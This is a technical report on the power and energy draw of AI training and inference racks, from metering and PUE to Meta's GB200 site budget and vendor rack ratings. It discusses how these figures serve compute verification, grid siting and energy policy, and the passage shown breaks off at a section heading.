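# Power and energy demands of AI training and inference racks, and their use in governance

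## What racks, training and inference are, and how their power is measured

An artificial-intelligence (AI) data centre is a site full of computers on which developers build AI models and run them for users. The computers stand in racks, cabinets of servers that share a power supply and cooling. Accelerators do most of the computing in an AI rack. These are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A rack of ordinary processors peaks at around 30 kilowatts, while a rack of current accelerators can draw more than 100, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on the power supply of large training sites.

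The racks do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. It includes the first long run on a huge body of data (pretraining) and later adjustment (fine-tuning). Inference runs a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer. Training can make the power draw of thousands of chips rise and fall together, whereas the power draw of inference follows user demand.

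Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours), and equals average power multiplied by hours. A site that averages 100 MW uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh, or 876 GWh, in a year. Dividing annual energy by the hours in a year gives the average power but not the peak. A site that alternates between 50 and 150 MW could use the same 876 GWh, but it needs a grid connection 50% larger than a site that draws a steady 100 MW.

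### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity typically reaches a large data centre at 13.8 kilovolts. An on-site substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear divides the supply. The current then passes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which store energy to cover short outages, and through power distribution units (PDUs). In a conventional building, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026), a busway then carries alternating current along the rows, each rack draws its share through fuses and circuit breakers, and power supplies in the rack convert it to direct current at 48 volts. Regulators on the servers' circuit boards lower this to about 1 volt for the chips. At 1 volt, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs 1,000 amperes, so even a very small resistance wastes a noticeable amount of power.

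Capacities shrink at each step of the power distribution. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. The site has five buildings of four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, which makes 60 in all. Each main switchboard carries about 3 MW, of which the planners assigned 2.7 MW to computing and 0.3 MW to cooling and other machinery. The main switchboards feed smaller switchboards, which feed power panels of up to 197.5 kW that supply the racks directly. Meta oversubscribes the lower levels, which means the ratings of the panels under a switchboard can add up to more than the switchboard's own rating. An inspector who sums the panel ratings will therefore overstate what the site can draw.

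Meters sit at several points along this path, and each one covers different equipment.

| Where the meter sits | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply to the site | Everything, including cooling and conversion losses | Cannot separate computing from the rest |
| UPS output | Computing equipment, plus losses between the UPS and the racks | Adds many racks together |
| Power panel | A few racks, and any cooling units on the same panel | No figure for a single rack |
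| Rack power supply | One rack | Can read high |
| Counters for the server's chips | Accelerators and, separately, ordinary processors | Leave out fans, network equipment and power-supply losses |

EU law specifies two of these points. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), as adopted, applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Operators must measure total energy ahead of the switchgear that switches the site between supplies, and computing energy at every UPS. They must also measure energy from backup generators separately.

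Rack readings need the most care. At Meta, the meter in a rack's power supply averages over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared these values with readings from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from sensors in the power panels, and found that the rack meters consistently read too high. The likely causes are the averaging method and the power supply's deliberately conservative design. They corrected for this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which matched the panel sensors best. An operator's rack and panel logs can therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with them.

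Chip counters give quicker readings. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) sampled them every tenth of a second at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, and cite an error of about ±5% for NVIDIA's counters. But the counters run on the operator's own machines, which is a problem for anyone who wants to check power use without trusting the operator.

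Comparing the site meter with the computing meter gives the industry's usual measure of overhead, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.10 means that cooling, conversion losses and other overheads add 10% to the computing load. The result depends on where the computing load is metered. The current standard from ISO/IEC (2026) distinguishes basic, intermediate and advanced measurement. RiT Tech's *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, a summary of the earlier edition, places the meter for these at the UPS output, the PDU output and the equipment's input, respectively. If a site draws 11 MW, with 10 MW leaving the UPS and 9.7 MW reaching the equipment, its PUE is 1.10 by the basic method and 1.13 by the advanced one.

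PUE also leaves out all losses inside the rack. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts these at 4–6% in the rack's power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators on the boards. With losses of 5% and 10%, only 100 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 kW of every 100 kW that enters a rack would reach the chips, but the PUE would be the same as if all of it did.

### Rated, provisioned and measured power

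A power figure for a chip, rack or site can mean the draw it was designed for, the power the operator has reserved for it, or the draw a meter has recorded. These values can differ enough to mislead a planner. An accelerator is usually rated by its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained draw its cooling must handle, which is 1,200 watts for the GB200. Meta initially reserved 960 watts per chip, because a lower limit slows each chip only slightly and lets more chips run on the same power supply. After measuring the running racks, engineers raised the limit to 1,020 watts.

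Measured power is usually lower than the rating. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests in which a server with H100 accelerators, an earlier NVIDIA chip, peaked at 8.4 kW during training, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW.

"Rated" has a second meaning in official forms. The European regulation defines installed power demand as the sum of the nominal demands of the computing equipment, and rated load as the most that the building's power and cooling systems can support. In a half-empty building, the installed demand is much lower than the rated load. Operators who cannot determine the installed demand may report the rated load instead, provided they say which they used, so two entries in the same column of the European database may not be comparable.

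A measured power figure should also state the period over which it was averaged. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, notes that data-centre GPUs can exceed their TDP for around 50 milliseconds while averaging no more than it over a full second. Whether a circuit breaker trips also depends on how long an overload lasts. One of Meta's power panels may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%. A peak in a one-second log is a different quantity from a peak in a fifteen-minute utility record, and is normally higher.

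### One training iteration

A large training job is a very long series of nearly identical cycles, called iterations. Usually, many copies of the model work on different pieces of data at once, and each iteration runs as follows.

1. In the forward pass, each accelerator takes its share of a small batch of training data and computes the model's predictions with the current parameters. A loss function turns the errors into a single number.
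2. In the backward pass, the accelerator works back through the model and computes a gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
3. The accelerators exchange their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce. With N accelerators, each ends up with the same average, g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N.
4. Every accelerator applies the same update. In the simplest method the new parameter is the old one minus η × g, where η is a small step size, and all copies of the model stay identical.

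The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model itself, which adds further exchanges within the two passes.

No accelerator can start the next iteration until the exchange has finished, so a chip's power draw rises and falls with each iteration. It is close to the chip's TDP during the arithmetic and can fall nearly to the idle level during the exchange. In the jobs that Choukse and colleagues describe, this cycle repeats every second or so to every few tens of seconds, and because all the chips follow it together, the swing reaches the grid connection. Engineers overlap part of the exchange with computation, but most jobs still have some waiting time at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for one another, would remove the shared cycle, but it would also reduce accuracy somewhat and make training converge less reliably.

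Because of the same dependence, when Ardestani and colleagues lowered the power limit of one server in a job, the rest of the job also slowed down and drew less power.

At longer intervals the job also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and often of the update method's working data, to permanent storage. If a chip or cable fails, the job restarts from the last checkpoint. Saving leaves the accelerators underused, which causes a further dip in power. Loading the model at the start and testing it during the run also interrupt the pattern. In the fine-tuning runs that Vercellino and colleagues measured, loading took about three minutes, and an evaluation followed every 48 steps.

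### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are fragments of text. About 100 tokens make up 75 English words. A model answers a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything in the cache.

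Processing a prompt and generating tokens use the same parameters on the same chip, but they run into different limits because they differ in how often the chip reuses each number it fetches from memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) calculates that memory bandwidth limits the speed of NVIDIA's H200 accelerator below about 206 operations per byte fetched, and arithmetic limits it above that. If each parameter takes up two bytes, generating one token for one user requires a multiplication and an addition per parameter, or one operation per byte. That is about 200 times too few to keep the arithmetic units busy. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can apply each fetched parameter 1,000 times, which raises the ratio to nearly 1,000 operations per byte.

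Operators narrow the gap by generating answers for many users in one batch, since all of them share the model's parameters. They cannot close it, because each conversation has its own key-value cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the part of the model that reads this cache stays limited by memory at any batch size. Other parts can become limited by arithmetic when the batch is large, so decode is mostly, but not always entirely, limited by memory.

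The difference in power draw between prefill and decode depends on the chip. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power briefly and decode as drawing less for longer. However, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found essentially the same average power in both phases on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board, because moving data in and out of memory consumes a good part of the power budget. Those devices are far smaller than a data-centre accelerator, so the result may not carry over in full, but memory traffic uses power on any chip.

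Decode usually uses most of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that the energy a request uses grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of output tokens, and that prefill's share is negligible. It also found that prefill takes more of the time once prompts pass a critical length. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can build up contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to NVIDIA, so prefill may well matter more for them.

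### Training racks and inference racks

The same rack can often run both training and inference. Meta's cluster can do either, and its planners sized the power supply for pretraining, which they treated as the more demanding case. Whole sites can also switch from training to inference. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would take all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, more than 300 MW and 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and said this would expand capacity for Claude's subscribers. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

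Chips sold for one purpose can also be used for others. Google's eighth generation of TPUs has separate models for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), but Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that "both chips can run various workloads". Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, also recommends the 8i for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores.

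Some racks are built only for inference. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX holds 256 chips with a total of only 128 gigabytes of very fast memory. In one configuration, it performs decode while a neighbouring Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA describes as the general-purpose machine of the pair, performs prefill. For racks that aren't specialised in this way, "training rack" and "inference rack" describe how the rack is used, which the operator can change without moving any equipment.

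### Three uses in governance

Power figures matter to governance in three areas, the first of which is monitoring computation. A verifier, an outside party that checks an operator's statements about its computing, could use power readings to estimate how much computation a site performs and whether it is training a model. The verifier would need power measurements from a meter it can trust, taken at intervals short enough to show training iterations.

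The second is siting, which depends on peak and provisioned megawatts because planners must decide years ahead where the grid can carry a load and which substations and lines to build. A permit based on steady inference may prove wrong when the tenant changes.

Energy policy mostly uses annual totals of energy consumption. The European Commission collects these in a database on the energy performance of data centres, and cites a projection that the sector's consumption will more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Annual totals can track that growth, but two sites with the same total can place very different demands on the grid from one second to the next.

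## How to estimate what a rack draws

Before a site opens, a regulator or planner can estimate its load in five steps, starting from the contents of a single rack.

1. Count the rack's components: accelerators, ordinary processors, switches, network cards, drives and fans.
2. Multiply each count by the power that one component should draw in the planned work, which can be less than its rating.
3. Add the losses in the voltage regulators and the rack's power supply.
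4. Derate the total, which means reducing it because the components rarely all peak at the same moment.
5. Add the rack's share of the power for the wider network, supporting servers and cooling.

A single formula covers the first four steps:

rack power = D × (n₁p₁u₁ + n₂p₂u₂ + …) ÷ (1 − L)

Here n is the number of components of one kind, p is the power of each, and u is the fraction of that power it uses in normal work. L is the fraction lost in the power supply, and D is the derating factor.

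### One of Meta's racks, part by part

Ardestani and colleagues published a budget of this kind for the racks in Meta's 150 MW site. Each rack holds 36 GB200 GPUs, and cables join two racks into one unit of 72. NVIDIA's design fits all 72 into a single rack. Meta split the unit across two racks to double each GPU's network bandwidth, which requires one CPU per GPU instead of one for every two.

| Component | Number | Watts each | Fraction used | Total watts |
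|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with its memory | 36 | 960 | 100% | 34,560 |
| Ordinary processor with its memory | 36 | 100 | 100% | 3,600 |
| Switch chip linking the GPUs | 18 | 580 | 90% | 9,396 |
| Solid-state drive | 36 | 15 | 60% | 324 |
| Controllers and boot drives | 18 | 50 | 50% | 450 |
| Fans | | | | 289 |
| Network cards, optical links, other switches and regulator losses | | | | 4,201 |
| Total, direct current | | | | 52,820 |

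Meta keeps the wattage of its network parts confidential, so the table's figure of 4,201 watts for them is the total minus the other entries. The GPUs take 65% of the total, so their power limit affects the result more than any other entry.

Losses in the power supply bring the estimate to 55.966 kW of alternating current at the rack's input. The planners then derated the whole rack and reserved 49.2 kW for it, which is 88% of the estimate, though they describe the factor as about 90%. Their general formula for power per GPU divides by this factor, which would raise the result, so anyone who reuses the formula should multiply by the factor instead.

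Without derating, the same rack comes to 72.1 kW, which is 16 kW higher. The fractions in the budget are too close to 100% to explain that gap, so the higher figure probably also includes the GPUs at their full 1,200 watts, which adds 8.6 kW.

Treating a nameplate total like this as the rack's draw overestimates the power that a known number of GPUs needs and underestimates the number of GPUs behind a known power draw. Meta's 83,000 GPUs fill about 2,306 racks, which need 113 MW at 49.2 kW each. At the nameplate 72.1 kW, they would need 166 MW, more than the whole site's 150 MW. A verifier who divided 113 MW by 72.1 kW per rack would estimate only about 1,570 racks and miss some 26,000 GPUs.

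### From the rack to the whole site

GPUs in different racks exchange data over a separate network with three layers of switches. Each pair of racks needs 11.1 kW for its share of these switches. The buildings have no piped cooling liquid, so two cooling racks stand beside each computing rack and transfer heat from its liquid loop to the air. Meta's planners also allowed 10% of rack power for storage and ordinary servers, and set aside 10 MW under the heading "region turn-up". Dividing each item by the number of GPUs it serves gives its power per GPU.

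| Item | Calculation | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Computing rack | 49,200 ÷ 36 | 1,367 |
| Network between racks | 11,100 ÷ 72 | 154 |
| Storage and ordinary servers | 10% of 1,367 | 137 |
| Cooling racks | 1,585 ÷ 36 | 44 |
| Turn-up reserve | 10 MW ÷ 83,000 | 120 |
| Total | | 1,822 |

Dividing 150 MW by 83,000 GPUs gives almost the same answer, 1,807 watts. A planner can therefore allow about 1.8 kW of facility power per GPU at a site like this, nearly twice the 960 watts reserved for the chip.

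That figure may leave out the cooling of the buildings. Meta used to allow 2.5 MW of computing power per main switchboard, and the site's 60 switchboards at 2.5 MW make exactly 150 MW. If the 150 MW was calculated this way, it excludes the 0.3 MW per switchboard for fans, pumps and chillers, which would add 18 MW and raise the total to about 2.0 kW per GPU. In summer, cooling can briefly need more than the planners allowed.

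The ratio is similar at other sites. Meta's planners calculated that the same 150 MW could run 108,000 of the older H100 chips at 700 watts each, or 1.39 kW per chip. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the computing load of 20,840 H100s at about 25.9 MW, which is 1.24 kW per chip before cooling. These figures are 1.8 to 2.0 times the chip's power limit. An inspector who knows only the number of chips at a site and their power limit can multiply the two and double the result for a first estimate of the site's power.

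If the rack's power is known but the cooling power is not, multiplying the rack's power by the site's PUE gives an estimate of the total. Schneider Electric's *Data center power density* gives typical PUE values of 1.10–1.20 for sites that pipe liquid to the chips and 1.55–1.67 for older air-cooled sites. With liquid cooling, a rack that draws 132 kW would need about 145–158 kW at the grid connection.

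Estimating the racks' load from the site's capacity tends to overstate it. At Meta, the racks don't divide evenly among the switchboards. The average main switchboard has about 160 kW to spare, but 13% have less than 50 kW. The fullest switchboard limits how far Meta can raise the power of a job that spans them all, so 5–10% of the site's power is stranded, meaning the racks can't use it.

### Why Meta runs its chips below their limit

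Electricity limited how much computing Meta could install, so its planners looked for the power limit per GPU that would give the most total output from 150 MW. Total output is the number of GPUs multiplied by the performance of each.

Lowering the power limit reduces performance only slightly at first. In Meta's simulations of pretraining, lowering it from 1,200 to 1,000 watts reduced each GPU's performance by only 5%. The GPU's memory runs just as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, and time spent waiting for the network doesn't depend on the power limit. Further cuts reduce performance more. At 900 watts the loss was 12%, and at 800 watts memory bandwidth fell by 15%. Switches and processors also draw the same power however slowly the GPUs run. For a fixed power budget, total output was 9% higher at 1,000 watts than at 1,200, but only 6% higher at 900.

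The planners chose 960 watts per GPU. They calculated that the site could hold 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or 86,000 at 960 watts, each 2.4 times as fast. The lower setting therefore gives about 11% more total performance. The network switches did not have enough ports for 86,000 GPUs, so Meta installed about 83,000, which by the same arithmetic reduces the gain to around 8%.

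Multiplying 83,000 chips by their 1,200-watt rating gives 99.6 MW for the GPUs alone, 20 MW more than Meta planned for with each chip limited to 960 watts. But the power limit is a software setting that the operator can raise later, so a permit that relies on the 960-watt figure should also limit the site's total draw.

Meta enforces its own limits with a program called Dimmer, which makes it safe to reserve 49.2 kW for a rack with an estimated draw of 56 kW. Dimmer reads the power through each switchboard or panel every second and averages it over seven seconds. When the average nears 97% of the equipment's limit, Dimmer lowers the power limits of the GPUs downstream, starting with those in less important jobs. In one test, engineers cut a panel's limit by 22% and started a demanding job on some of its servers. The servers running less important jobs then drew about 7% less power. The demanding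 job ran for one minute, and the cap stayed on for six minutes after it ended.

### Checking the estimate against meters

Once the racks are running, an operator can replace the estimate with meter readings, provided someone has checked the meters' accuracy. Meta's rack meters read high, so its engineers used corrected values, taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings.

To revise the GPU power limit, they ran a benchmark model, sampled the power every three seconds, and found that the 70th percentile of the samples matched the rack's budget at a limit of 1,020 watts. The change made the expected workloads 2–3% faster. Across 83,000 GPUs, an extra 60 watts per GPU adds up to 5 MW, some of which would not have shown up in the raw readings.

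This correction suits one power supply design at one company. A verifier at another site would need to repeat the comparison with panel sensors before relying on rack readings, preferably using panels that feed only computing and cooling racks, as Meta's engineers did. The 70th percentile is also a poor guide to peaks, since three in ten readings are higher. Even a correct reading can include power that does no useful work, because Meta's smoothing software runs dummy calculations on GPUs during pauses in training.

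### How ordinary racks compare

The usual benchmark for ordinary racks is an annual survey by AFCOM, an association for people who run data centres. In *The Data Center Density Dilemma*, Kleyman (2026) reports that the average rack reached 27 kW in 2026, up from 16 kW in 2025 and 6.1 kW in the survey's first edition. Meta's 49.2 kW rack draws nearly twice the 2026 average, and an NVIDIA rack with 72 GB200s can draw almost five times that average.

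A site's racks can average 27 kW without any of them drawing close to that. For example, 87 racks at 12 kW and 13 racks at 130 kW average 27 kW. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* (2026) points out that AFCOM's members mostly run traditional data centres, so the survey gives little weight to the largest AI sites. Upsite expects the average to approach 100 kW by the end of the decade, with many data centres still at 10–50 kW per rack and a few very large ones near 1,000 kW.

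The average can show that the industry is changing, but it is therefore a poor guide to any particular building. A planner who multiplied it by the number of racks in an AI site would get a load several times too low. Kleyman also does not define density, so the figure could refer to provisioned or measured power. Rob Roy, the chief executive of the data-centre company Switch, has called kilowatts per rack a myth as a measure of density, but it remains useful for estimating electrical load as long as the racks compared hold similar equipment.

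### Published figures for GPU racks

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, called NVL72, draw more power with each generation. A reference design for the GB200 version allows up to 132 kW per rack, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Schneider Electric co-develops GB200 NVL72 reference architecture with Nvidia*. Converge Digest gives up to 142 kW for the later GB300 version.

Manufacturers' figures for the current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, run from 227 to 246 kW. NVIDIA uses 227 kW, the rack's TDP with its GPUs at their highest power setting, MaxP. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for the same 227 kW, while GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW. Schneider Electric gives the highest figure, 246 kW, but does not explain how it calculated it.

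Counting components gives a rough check on the published figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that each GPU is rated at 2.3 kW, raised from 1.8 kW during development. At 2.3 kW, 72 GPUs draw 166 kW. Ardestani and colleagues describe GPUs as typically accounting for about 70% of a rack's power. If that share holds here, the rack draws 237 kW. All the published figures are therefore plausible as maximum ratings, but an estimate based on the older 1.8 kW rating would understate the power of the GPUs alone by 36 kW.

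NVIDIA states that thermal design power (TDP) "is not a prediction of observed workload power". It advises operators to size each rack's wiring and cooling for the MaxP setting, but to size the building's water loop for MaxQ, a lower setting that gives the most performance per watt. Multiplying 227 kW by the number of racks will therefore overstate the computing load of a site that manages its power this way.

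Supermicro also gives a whole-site figure of 5 MW for a block of 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks. That is 4.3 kW per GPU, or 1.9 times the reported chip rating, which is consistent with the ratio at Meta.

Comparing racks by total power can mislead when they hold different numbers of GPUs. Meta's 36-GPU rack, with 49 kW reserved for it, looks far less demanding than NVIDIA's, but two Meta racks, with 72 GPUs between them, have 98 kW reserved. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and Future Outlook* (2025) rates an air-cooled rack from the same generation as the GB300 NVL72 at no more than 60 kW with 32 GPUs. That is less than half the GB300 NVL72's 142 kW, but the power per GPU is nearly the same, at 1.9 kW against 2.0 kW.

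The hardware a product name refers to can also change. Kleyman cites a forecast of 600 kW for a single rack called Rubin Ultra NVL576, due in 2027. NVIDIA now describes the NVL576 as eight racks of 72 GPUs each, so the 600 kW forecast no longer applies to the product with that name.

### Racks designed for inference

Several companies now make accelerators mainly or only for inference, but few publish how much power a full rack draws. The table lists inference racks alongside general-purpose GPU racks and Google's training rack.

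| Rack | Main use | Accelerators | Published rack power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's GB200 rack | Training and inference | 36 | 49.2 kW provisioned |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | Training and inference | 72 | Up to 132 kW |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | Training and inference | 72 | Up to 142 kW |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Training and inference | 72 | 227 kW TDP; others give up to 246 kW |
| Google TPU 8t | Training | 32 | None |
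| Google TPU 8i | Inference | Not published | None |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Inference | 256 | None |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference | About 48 | None; about 36 kW for the chips |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Inference | Not published | 160 kW, as announced in 2025 |
| Qualcomm AI250 | Inference | Not published | 140 kW; 160 kW when announced |

Qualcomm (2025) announced its AI200 and AI250 racks at 160 kW each, but its current product page, *Data Center*, lists the AI250 at 140 kW. The company doesn't explain the change or say whether the figure is a maximum. An application that quotes either number should include its date and the exact configuration.

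The number of Maia 200 chips in one of Microsoft's racks can be calculated from the size of the largest system. Lockwood's *Maia 200* gives a maximum of 6,144 chips, and ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a system of about 6,000 chips in 128 racks, with a TDP of 750 watts per chip. Dividing 6,144 by 128 gives 48 chips per rack, or 12 of the four-chip trays described in Microsoft's *Maia 200*. At 750 watts each, 48 chips draw 36 kW. If the chips take 60–75% of the rack's power, roughly as in GPU racks, the whole rack would draw about 50–60 kW. The chip's power is also uncertain, since heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists 880 watts, 17% above the TDP that Microsoft presented.

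NVIDIA gives no wattage for the Groq 3 LPX, though it designed the rack to fit the same power and cooling limits as its GPU racks. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* mentions one analyst's figure of 600 watts per chip, which the publication could not confirm. If it is right, the rack's 256 chips alone would draw about 154 kW. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), an account of a technical presentation on the rack, gives no power figure either.

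Google has separate chips for training and inference, which would allow the cleanest comparison, but it has published no power figure for either. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 9,600 training chips in 300 racks, or 32 per rack. A reviewer who needs a Google rack's power draw will have to ask the company.

### Whether inference racks draw less

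A rack's power draw depends on the design of its chips, how many it holds and how hard they work. The same rack usually draws less when it runs inference than when it runs training, but the published figures don't support a general rule that racks built for inference draw less than racks built for training.

Some inference chips have low power ratings. Microsoft's is rated at 750 watts, well below the 1,200 watts of a GB200. But inference needs more memory for each unit of arithmetic, which can make a chip larger. ServeTheHome reports that Google's inference chip has eight stacks of memory and its training chip has six. The inference chip is also larger. Without wattages for the two chips, nobody outside Google can tell which draws more power.

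A rack's power draw can depend more on how many chips it holds than on which chips they are. Qualcomm's AI250 inference rack is rated at 140 kW, slightly more than a GB200 NVL72, which can train models. Inference racks are also getting denser. Google Cloud has announced a version of its inference chip, the TPU 8i Max, that fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space. A low rack figure may mean only that the maker put fewer chips in each rack, and the site then needs more racks for the same work.

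The best evidence for lower draw comes from inference on general-purpose racks. In tests with one language model on each type of rack, NVIDIA cut the provisioned power of a GB200 NVL72 by 28%, from 125 to 90 kW, and that of a Vera Rubin NVL72 by 26%, from 136 to 101 kW, without reducing the amount of work done. NVIDIA says sites with a lot of training will average more power per rack and can fill fewer rack positions at first.

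NVIDIA was promoting the software that made these cuts possible. The software moves power between racks and tunes the chips, so the savings do not measure the difference between training and inference alone. NVIDIA also does not explain why the 136 kW starting point is far below the rack's 227 kW TDP. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that AI training uses more than 80% of a data centre's computing capacity on average, compared with 50–60% for cloud computing. But cloud computing includes many kinds of work, so the lower figure may not apply to a busy inference service.

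For a new site, a planner should take the rack's rating from the maker's documents and the expected draw from the operator's workload, and ask for both figures in writing. If the racks can train models, the wiring and the grid connection have to allow for the power that training draws, even if the first tenant plans only to run inference.

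## How to compare training and inference loads over time

How much training and inference loads differ depends on the time scale, and readings suited to one scale can hide what happens on another. For example, an hourly average does not show a power swing that repeats every two seconds.

| Time scale | Training | Inference | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Thousands of chips rise and fall together | Separate requests largely average out | Several per second |
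| Days | A large run is steady day and night, and queues of smaller jobs run into the night | Follows users' working hours | Hourly |
| Life of a model | Energy spent mostly before release | Energy that builds up as long as the service runs | Energy totals for each kind of work |

### Swings within seconds

Choukse and colleagues published the best public record of a large training job's power use, taken from a production job on racks of H100 servers. They split the recording into its component frequencies to find how fast the load swings between near TDP and near idle. Most of the energy in the swings lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, cycles per second), so the load mostly rises and falls at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second. Generators and long transmission lines can resonate at similar frequencies, so grid operators worry about damage.

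The swing grows in proportion to the number of chips in the job. If each of 20,000 H100s fell from 700 watts to an idle draw of about 73 watts, the load would drop by 12.5 MW and recover within seconds. Dips at checkpoints last longer. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), power falls steeply and rises sharply again tens of seconds later.

A meter must take more than two readings per cycle to capture a swing, so a 3 Hz swing requires more than six readings a second. Meta's rack meters, which average over a full second, would smooth out the fastest swings.

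Inference has no shared cycle. At any moment some servers are reading prompts, others are generating answers and a few are waiting for work, and when one server's power falls another's is likely to be rising. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take 10,000 servers that each spend half their time at 2,800 watts and half idling at 420 watts. If they all switch together, the total jumps between 4.2 and 28 MW. If each switches independently, the total stays close to its average of 16.1 MW. A single server typically deviates from its own average by 1,190 watts, but independent deviations partly cancel, so the deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of servers:

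1,190 W × √10,000 = 119 kW

That is 0.7% of the load. For the same servers in step, the deviation is 11.9 MW, a hundred times larger.

Fluctuations in the servers' power cancel less when they are positively correlated. If N servers each have a typical deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the deviation of the total is σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)). A correlation of 0.01 raises the total's deviation in the example from 119 kW to about 1.2 MW. Real requests have common causes. A news event can send many users to a chatbot at once, and an AI agent can split one task into many simultaneous requests. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026), which estimates the yearly electricity an institution's AI use requires, leaves out both effects and warns against inferring peak demand from its annual totals.

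Uptime Intelligence says inference doesn't create electrical patterns like those of training. That is probably right for a service with millions of separate users, but less certain for a site where a few customers run large fleets of agents.

### Profiles measured on the same servers

Vercellino and colleagues ran fine-tuning, image-model training and inference on identical servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, so differences between chips don't affect the comparison. Each server has four H100 GPUs rated at 700 watts each and two CPUs rated at 360 watts each, for a total of 3,520 watts, excluding fans and other parts. An idle server draws 420 watts, or 12% of that total. In a stress test with dense arithmetic, each GPU reached 696 watts, so the GPUs can draw almost their full rating under heavy load.

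| Work | Servers used | Power recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters (Llama-2 70B) | 2 to 16 | Rapid swings at every step, with pauses for evaluation |
| Training an image generator (Stable Diffusion v2) | 1 to 16 | 12 to 48 kW on 16 servers |
| Inference with a language model (Llama-3 70B) | 1 | Levels off at about 2.8 kW |

In both training jobs, the standard deviation of power rose linearly with the number of servers, as expected if their loads rose and fell together. If the loads varied independently, eight times as many servers would increase the standard deviation by a factor of only about 2.8. Power swung during fine-tuning because the servers alternated between computation and data exchange, and also because data moved between the GPUs and CPU memory, where the software kept part of its working data to save space on the GPUs.

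The widest power swings in the image job, between about 0.75 and 3 kW per server on 16 servers, had a different cause. The paper attributes them to the evaluation phases, when the partly trained model generates test images. Generating an image takes many repeated passes through the model, with pauses while the chips wait for one another. So power can also swing widely when chips are generating outputs, if one job coordinates them.

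For inference, the researchers first submitted all the prompts at once. Power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325 and then levelled off at 2.8 kW. Runs lasted about 10 to 85 seconds, and doubling the maximum answer length roughly doubled the time. They then fed the server a continuous stream of coding and conversation requests for three minutes at a time, which is closer to how a commercial service works. Power again levelled off near 2.8 kW, at 25 requests a second, but occasionally dropped suddenly.

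Beyond that point, extra requests increased users' waiting times and the number of tokens per second but hardly changed the power. A reading of 2.8 kW therefore shows that a server is busy but reveals little about how many requests it is handling.

### From single jobs to a simulated site

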